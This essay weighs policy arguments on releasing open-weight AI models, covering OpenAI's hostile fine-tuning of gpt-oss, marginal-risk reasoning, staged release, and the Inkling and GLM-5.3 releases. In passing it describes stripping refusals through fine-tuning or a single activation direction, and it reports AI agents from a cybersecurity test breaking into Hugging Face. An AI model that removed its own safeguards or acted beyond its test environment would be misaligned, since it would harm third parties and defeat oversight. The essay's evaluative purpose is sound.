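A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the missing controls could matter. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse a model, and 0.1% of these would succeed if nobody interfered, which is one success a month. If the weights are public and people use them for twelve months before moving on to something better, the expected total is 12 successes.

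Suppose that the same model is available only through an API. The provider blocks 95% of the attempts, so 50 get through each month and produce 0.05 successes a month. After three months the provider notices the problem and withdraws the model, for a total of 0.15 successes.

| Release | Attempts blocked | Months in use | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0% | 12 | 12 |
| API with strong controls | 95% | 3 | 0.15 |
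| API with weak controls | 50% | 12 | 6 |

Open weights lead to 80 times as many successes as the strong API. Blocking accounts for a factor of 20 and early withdrawal for a factor of 4. If the provider blocks only half the attempts and never withdraws the model, the ratio falls from 80 to 2.

The same numbers give open weights a lower threshold. Suppose society will accept at most 0.6 successes from each release. The strong API could then host a model with which 0.4% of unhindered attempts succeed, but a developer could publish weights only if the rate were 0.005% or less. Nobody knows exactly how success depends on capability, so this 80-fold difference does not mean that the published model must be 80 times less capable. The limit for the weak API would be 0.01%, only twice the limit for open weights.

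The example assumes that the altered model has the same success rate as the original, which favors open weights. If hostile fine-tuning doubled that rate, open weights would lead to 24 successes, 160 times as many as the strong API. But the example may overstate how many people would misuse open weights, since some who would type a dangerous request into a website will not go to the trouble of running a large model themselves.

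Every term in the calculation is a factual question: how many people try, how often they would succeed, how many of them a provider stops, how quickly it withdraws a dangerous model, and how long published weights stay in use. An average blocking rate is not enough, because the 5% who get through may include the most capable attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists whether access controls restrain "the actors of greatest concern" among often unresolved empirical questions. People who accept all the reasoning in this view can therefore still disagree about a particular model.

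### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI carried out the best-known worst-case evaluation before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It did so because, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and the company could not then add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

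In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker's part using OpenAI's own training system. First they trained the larger model to refuse almost nothing, without damaging its general abilities. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

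The team compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by trickery.

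One biology test shows why the released version is a poor guide to what a modified version can do. The test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. On another test, which involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the altered version scored lower than the experts even though the team had trained it specifically for the task.

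The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It generally scored highest among the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. The team had not fine-tuned the other open-weight models in the same way, so this comparison was between a worst-case version of one model and versions of the others closer to their released form.

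Hostile training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. The altered version did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

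OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. A comparison with what other open models could already do, which concerns marginal risk, also contributed. A developer can therefore judge a model by its worst modified form and still release it.

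However, OpenAI did not adopt the lower threshold that Tse and colleagues recommend, and held gpt-oss to the same High level that it used for hosted models. A few weeks earlier it had launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that it treated as High in biology. Customers could use that model because OpenAI kept it behind an interface with safeguards. A lower threshold would make a difference for a model just below High, which would have none of those protections once its weights were public.

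Outsiders could check only part of the work. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and only part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Readers can see the altered model's scores but cannot tell how close it came to the threshold for High.

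Few developers have gone even this far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluations were designed for closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. They propose a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and compare them with what developers did for 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met approaches one to four, and most met none of them.

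### Which attacker should the test imagine?

Worst-case tests face two opposing objections. The first is that they underestimate determined attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were basic, and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. METR's reviewers could propose only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. Nobody asked them about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or about a biology start-up that might extensively retrain the model for its own research and then publish it. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although people can also make a model less safe by compressing it or merging it with another.

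The other objection is that the tests overestimate what ordinary attackers can do, since they don't have a million dollars or OpenAI's training system. Wallace and colleagues say that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. Tse and colleagues accept that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

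Both objections can be right about the same test, because they concern different kinds of attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that evaluators specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Each result would then apply to a particular kind of attacker, and readers would be less likely to apply it to all attackers.

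A developer learns more from a well-resourced test when it fails to produce a dangerous model than when it succeeds. If a skilled team with a million dollars cannot make a model dangerous, a beginner with a rented computer is unlikely to manage it. A beginner might still fail where the team succeeds, unless someone publishes the altered copy.

People publish copies of models with the refusals removed, because removing them takes little work and many users dislike them. Strengthening a rare and dangerous skill takes much more work, and a government or criminal group that did it might prefer to keep the result private. The argument that one altered copy can serve many users is therefore stronger for removed safeguards than for strengthened skills. It would be reasonable to assume that every attacker can get a model without refusals, but that only some can get one with strengthened skills.

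Suppose that, of the 1,000 monthly attempts in the earlier example, 990 come from ordinary users with a stripped copy, who succeed 0.05% of the time, and 10 come from specialists with a strengthened copy, who succeed 2% of the time. The expected number of successes is about 0.7 a month. Treating everyone as a specialist would give 20, and treating everyone as an ordinary user would give 0.5. The specialists make 1% of the attempts but account for more than a quarter of the successes, so a developer needs to know about both groups.

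The charge of underestimating attackers is harder to answer, because no test before release can cover methods that people invent afterwards. A developer can leave a margin of safety for them, which is another argument for a lower threshold. It can also repeat the tests later, although by then it can only warn people about the weights.

Newer models also need their own tests. In 2025, every model OpenAI tested failed on the simulated networks. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss, but that finding is not a sound basis for judging GLM 5.3 safe.

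As models improve, it will also become harder to rule out dangerous capabilities through testing. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A company can respond to such doubt about a hosted model by adding safeguards and monitoring its use. Under a strict worst-case rule, the same doubt about an open-weight model would prevent its release, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

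## The view that only the risk added by a release counts

Some people judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. They argue that if three equally capable models are free to download, withholding a fourth protects hardly anyone, even if hostile fine-tuning would make it dangerous. A worst-case test measures what attackers could do with a model, but marginal risk also depends on what they could already do without it.

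This reasoning seems to suit models better than solvents. A second tonne of solvent in a river can do as much damage as the first, but an attacker who already has one model gains much less from another of equal ability, because one downloaded copy can answer any number of questions.

The approach spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be measured against those of closed models and other existing technologies.

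### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security into six steps for assessing marginal risk. Their 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which have an interest in open models. One of the threats they assessed was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

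| Step | What the assessor asks | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, search for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Serious, because attackers have long had automated search tools and need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layered security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
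| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Probably, since they can use the same models and know their own systems better |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does this answer assume? | Defenders invest in good tools, and better models do not greatly favor attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. At step four they also compared open models with hosted ones. Security engineers routinely look for flaws, so the provider of a hosted model may not be able to tell which customers are attackers.

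The sixth step has turned out to be the most important. In April 2026, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. By October, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks. The six steps are still useful, but an assessor would have to redo steps four to six, and the answer might no longer be "low".

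The same steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, but users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and then share the tuned models with people who had no expertise. Some of these models ran on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak, so this view does not always favor release.

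They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Studies with these gaps cannot show that open models add risk or that the added risk is small.

### Why the model alone settles little

Two members of that team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, went further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

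Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The words are harmless, and the danger is in the linked web page, which the model never processes. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses are a better defence, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

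They make a similar point about biological weapons, arguing that dangerous information is already online and that the harder steps are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions a model could answer along the way would be about ordinary biology. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Engineers in older fields also assess risk in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on advanced AI tends to consider the model apart from any specific use. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk, likewise treats risk as changing with a model's data, computing resources and conditions of use. Jessop similarly claims that no solvent is green for every use.

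A direct reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues that some make sense inside it. The right place depends on the threat. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits phishing because email companies have spent two decades building filters that nearly every attack must pass through. There is no equivalent filter between an attacker who has found a new software flaw and a hospital that has not patched it.

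Their argument also gives some support to API-only release. If a model cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones, someone has to look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests. The AI Snake Oil essay grants that providers of closed models can do this, and that it is far easier than building safety into the model. But providers had published too little for outsiders to know how well it worked.

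### What openness adds

A release can also reduce harm, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps provide no way to weigh benefits against risks. Supporters of open weights therefore add a separate argument about what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed.

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of an API-only model. According to Thinking Machines, researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for example, that they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity. Closed developers also retire old models, which makes it hard for scientists to repeat each other's experiments. But researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a model's biases to their origin.

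Users also lose some say over how a model behaves when a company hosts it, because the company decides for everyone, whereas people with the weights can make their own choices. Kapoor and colleagues add that a variety of customised models could prevent one flaw from affecting everybody at once. But Tse and colleagues warn that a large share of products may be built on a few popular open models, and that developers may not install the fixes. Releasing weights is therefore more likely to give people control over models than to limit how many people a single flaw affects.

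Open release may not spread power through the whole industry, either. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration in the market for chips and computing.

### The case made by Nvidia and its allies

Nvidia, the leading supplier of those chips, campaigned for open weights in July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter backing them. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed. Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding partners include security firms and Visa.

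The main evidence in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* is a break-in at Hugging Face. Staff there wanted AI to help analyse the attack, but closed tools blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, and contained the attack. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, the intruders were AI agents from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI.

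Nvidia argues that misuse is not unique to open models and that safety depends on everything around a model, including permissions, logs and identity checks. It asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns that broad restrictions would concentrate power and vulnerability in a few closed providers.

Nvidia also stands to gain from open weights, because organisations that run their own models need hardware. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the full version of the open-weight model Inkling needs eight or sixteen high-end processors, depending on the type, and lists only Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* describes a separate Nvidia project to develop open models on the company's cloud. Closed developers also buy Nvidia's chips, but having many buyers would make Nvidia less dependent on a few large ones.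 Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model under their own control, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download one. A provider could have vetted Hugging Face's security team in advance and removed the filters for them, although Hugging Face would still have had to send confidential records to another company during the attack.

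### Inkling as a worked case

On 15 July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and audio. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly considered whether publishing it would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also looked at whether features such as image and audio input would make a harmful skill easier to use.

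Its own staff ran three groups of tests. The first covered dangerous knowledge and skills in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

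Four outside organisations then tested it before release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks and weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

None found that Inkling meaningfully increased risk over existing open models or had meaningfully weaker safeguards. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and cyber tests on them. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

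The public scores fit the claim that stronger open models already existed. On a test of command-line programming tasks, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. But the Thinking Machines model card gives no audio scores for other open models, so readers cannot tell from it whether Inkling added anything in audio.

Neither the card nor the company's longer account gives scores for the versions without refusals, so readers have to take much of the rest on trust. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The company also describes fine-tuning only to remove refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. Inkling might look less ordinary after similar training, but so might the models it was compared with.

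The added risk also depends on which models a release is compared with. Few developers of open models have tested them as thoroughly as Paskov's team recommends, so a new model can be no worse than its rivals while nobody knows how dangerous those rivals are. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Small additions can add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable. As an invented example, suppose developers accept any release that raises the total risk by no more than 10%, and every release uses the full allowance:

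| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

A stricter limit may only make each step smaller. If the limit were 5%, a developer could reach the same 10% through two releases that each added 4.9%. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and adds that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

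Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen AI companies and organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Some would consider weakening their safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The least careful company could then set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

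A model that only matches its rivals can still add risk. Attackers may not know about the most dangerous existing model, may find it hard to use, or may combine two models with different strengths. Accidents are also likely to increase with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second equally bad chatbot will harm more people, much as a second tonne of solvent does.

Supporters of the marginal-risk view can fairly reply that if one release adds no risk, a hundred such releases also add none. But developers usually conclude that a release adds no *material* risk, and their tests are probably too imprecise to tell no increase from an increase of a few per cent.

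Chemical regulators can avoid this problem because ECHA's river calculation includes the amount of a chemical already in the water. If the safe level is 2 micrograms per litre and the background is already 1.9, a factory that adds 0.2 fails, even though the same discharge into clean water would pass. Applying this to AI would require a measure of the total risk from all available models and an agreed limit on that risk, and neither exists.

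### The first release at a new level

When a developer publishes the most capable open model so far, there is no equally capable open model to compare it with. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* showed why this matters with an example about building AI rather than publishing it. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first such system is not safe enough to prevent disaster. One developer creates a 72% chance of disaster, two create 86.4% and three create 89.3%. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points only because the earlier developers had already created most of the risk.

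Published capabilities may follow the same pattern. A developer who releases the tenth model able to write serious cyberattacks can truthfully say that it adds little risk, which would not have been true of the first.

The first developer can compare its model with hosted ones instead, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss against o3. But a fair comparison must include the hosted model's safeguards, because publishing an equally capable model adds less risk if those safeguards are weak. Kapoor and colleagues ask assessors to check how well these safeguards work rather than assume that closed models are safer.

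Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases above that level would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and those well below it would get simpler checks. The best open models usually trail the best closed ones, so even the most capable open model ever released could qualify for the simpler checks.

### Fixed baselines

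The obvious way to account for cumulative risk is to measure every release against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers have been inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a moving baseline could let overall risk rise undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release against the previous one.

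*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how a fixed baseline can work. For each of several kinds of attack, including phishing, it estimates the risk if criminals get no significant benefit from AI and the risk if all of them make full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, including any risk from earlier releases that would otherwise be part of the baseline.

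A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it counts the effects of earlier releases against each new one. In the invented example, the total risk after ten releases is 159% above the starting point, but it would still be 136% above if the tenth developer had not released its model. Likewise, if Thinking Machines had withheld Inkling, GLM 5.2 would have stayed online.

A developer needs the moving baseline to see what its own decision would change, while a government needs the fixed baseline to see whether the whole series of releases has added too much risk. A developer that reports only the risk measured from the moving baseline leaves out the total, which might be a reason to stop the series.

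Companies can limit the damage in the meantime. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI has said that it would weaken its safeguards in response to a rival only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend means the release threshold should change. But each company sees mainly its own models. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise in risk is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

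## The view that access should be opened in stages

Developers have several options between a monitored website and a public download. People who hold a third view support staged release, in which developers work through those options one step at a time, widening access and deciding after each step whether to go further. They treat enclosed and dispersed use as two ends of a range, much as the EPA's recommendations distinguish a drain that leads to a sewage works from one that leads straight to a river.

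### From publishing a model to making it usable

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. Over nine months it released four versions, from the smallest to the largest, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Most later proposals instead keep the model the same and loosen the controls on it in stages.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews systems from 2018 to 2022 and describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data. More open access makes a model easier for outsiders to study but its risks harder for the developer to control. Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a way of moving between them. Solaiman treats the choice of users as a separate decision, so a vetted researcher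 might have the weights while the public has only a chat window.

Two years later, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Beyond Release* (2025) that publishing a model does not make it usable. People also need hardware and money, software they can operate, and a model that suits their task and language. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines, even at reduced precision, required at least eight Nvidia processors costing about $200,000 in total, plus servers. Sending the same model a million tokens (word fragments) of input through an API cost $5. A hosted model can therefore reach more people than a published one, including malicious people with few technical skills.

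Developers cannot count on expensive hardware to limit exposure to an open-weight model for long after release. The full version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that compressed versions were available from the day Z.ai published the weights, and that one of 467 gigabytes would just fit on a desktop Mac costing a little over €10,000.

### What the provider keeps at each step

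The table combines Solaiman's levels with the stages that Thinking Machines describes. Some of the entries are inferences.

| Step | What the provider can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything its staff do with the model | The model and all its controls | All use |
| Vetted partners, on the provider's servers | Each partner's identity and requests | The model and its filters | Any partner's access |
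| Monitored API | Requests and answers, but not what customers do with them | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | Any account, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training examples as well as requests and answers | The filters around each customised version | Any customised version |
| Controlled download | Who received a copy | Later versions only | Further downloads |
| Public weights | Download counts, and altered versions that people post publicly | Later versions, which users may ignore | Its own distribution |

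Control declines gradually as far as hosted fine-tuning, then drops sharply once anyone outside has the weights.

With hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, called Tinker, and argues that it provides most of the benefits of openness. The provider can still monitor use, keep its guardrails and revoke access. The company accepts that customers could do more damage with it than with an ordinary API. Fine-tuning can undo trained refusals in a hosted model too, so the provider has to rely more on filters outside the model.

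Some of the missing benefits matter a great deal to particular users. A hospital would still have to send its patient notes to another company, and it would lose its customised model if that company closed the service. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy and stable access among the main advantages of running a model locally.

In a controlled download, only approved users receive the weights. This resembles the arrangement for transported intermediates in European chemical law, where the supplier knows its customers but may have only their assurances about how they handle the substance. Solaiman considers this gating a useful but unreliable barrier, because recipients can pass the files to colleagues or strangers. Hosting a model does not guarantee that its weights stay secret either. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights,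 and they leaked 12 days later.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients, 39% with 50, and 87% with 200. A controlled download is therefore better suited to a few auditors than to hundreds of companies.

### The most open option the evidence supports

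Thinking Machines proposes that, at each step, a developer choose the most open option the evidence supports and use what it learns to decide on the next step. The evidence concerns both the model and how ready the people who would have to defend against its misuse are.

Different stages help different people prepare. Defenders with early access can find and patch weaknesses in their systems. If they can also fine-tune the model, they can build better tools, as the winning team did in a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Vetted safety researchers can examine the weights themselves. Monitored public access then lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model.

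Under this rule, a developer needs evidence before it widens access and a reason to stay closed once it has that evidence. The stages do not have to end in public weights. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough later if defences improve.

Thinking Machines leaves four questions open: what evidence should permit the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should halt progress, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The answers are most of what a developer would need to apply the rule. Until someone provides them, two companies with identical test results could stop at different stages and both claim to have followed the rule.

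For a model that finds software flaws, one criterion could be that software makers have fixed 90% of the serious flaws that partners found with it. The 90% is only an example, but outsiders could check whether a developer had met a target like this. Tse and colleagues add the useful requirement that developers repeat the relevant tests when the method of release changes. Good results from a filtered API would then not be enough to justify releasing the weights for download.

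Evidence from one stage can also be a poor guide to the next. Suppose 100,000 people use a monitored API and the provider finds no serious misuse. Even if its monitoring is perfect, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000, the usual 95% upper limit when no cases are found among 100,000 people. If a million people then download the weights, that rate would mean about 30 serious misusers. The number could be higher, because anyone planning serious harm has a reason to avoid the monitored API and wait for the weights.

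Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also propose tiers of release in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. They want a model's openness to depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than on ideology or commercial pressure.

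"Demonstrated safety" sounds stricter than "the evidence supports", but either could be strict or lax depending on who judges the evidence. A developer that judges its own evidence is still under the commercial pressure that Özcan and colleagues want to exclude, which is a good argument for having someone else make the decision, or at least review it.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues start from the level of risk and match a form of release to it:

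| Zone | Level of risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously altered versions | Public weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by developers and hosting platforms | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, access for specific uses, or an API while the developer assesses the weights |
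| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line in a field such as cyberattack or biology | Developer suspends or postpones release and reassesses the model |

The yellow zone causes the most difficulty. A provider can manage a yellow-zone risk in a hosted model with identity checks, filters and monitoring, but loses these controls once the weights are public. Evidence that a yellow-zone model is tolerable behind an API therefore does not justify publishing its weights.

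Staged release is one of the yellow-zone options, but its last stage may be publishing the weights. The scheme is most consistent if a model must qualify as green before that stage, either because the developer has made it less dangerous or because society has become better prepared. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend its release and has to rely on measures that others take. Tse and colleagues also want developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models, because nobody knows how long the safeguards on those models will last.

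### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained it to find software flaws, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that its cyber skills developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

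The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI describes a staged release in which vetted partners evaluated the model first, Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on launch day that the model was already available through Z.ai's coding subscription. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the subscription's price as $18 to $168 a month and also lists an API, although the weights were not yet out.

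Some partners probably did start earlier, since Z.ai announced on 14 August that the model had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects. Their head start over paying customers must therefore have come mostly before the announcement, and its length is unclear. The two-week delay applied to the weights, while anyone with a subscription could use the hosted model. The delay still made a difference to safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights.

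Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber skills. The model's licence requires a security review only of companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Anyone else could download it without vetting, so Z.ai moved from a hosted service to public weights without a stage of controlled downloads in between. The model's Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a month, though one user can account for many of these.

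A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. That is some progress, even if Concordia is hardly a neutral judge of its co-author. Cornelißen observes that outsiders cannot tell what the delay achieved. The model card gives benchmark scores but no results from the additional safety evaluation. Z.ai had also set the length of the delay before it finished testing. It could have postponed the release again, but it gave outsiders no criterion for judging whether it should. (Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later criticised the model's safeguards as too weak.)

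The delay could achieve less because GLM-5.2's weights were already public. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and all of its gains came from further training. That training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. A well-resourced team could have tried to make similar gains with GLM-5.2 without waiting for Z.ai. Assessors should therefore judge a release partly by what further training might soon add to the model.

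### Is the delay worth its cost?

Tse and colleagues argue that waiting preserves a choice, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. This is the natural reply to the objection that staged release only postpones an irreversible step.

The value of that choice depends on what the developer might learn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that publishing a model would do a net harm of 100 units, and each month of delay deprives the public of 1 unit of benefit. A three-month stage loses 3 units of benefit. It is worthwhile if it has a 60% chance of revealing the danger in time, since it then prevents an expected 6 units of harm, but not if the chance is only 20%, which reduces the expected harm prevented to 2 units. A two-week stage loses about half a unit, so it needs only a 5% chance of revealing the danger to break even. But if the developer would publish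 on the planned date whatever it found, the tests would prevent none of this harm.

Delay can still help defenders in that case, because they can fix flaws before attackers have the weights. The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that stayed closed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's limited release of the model helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had four to five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. However, a flaw remains dangerous until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws found overstates the protection.

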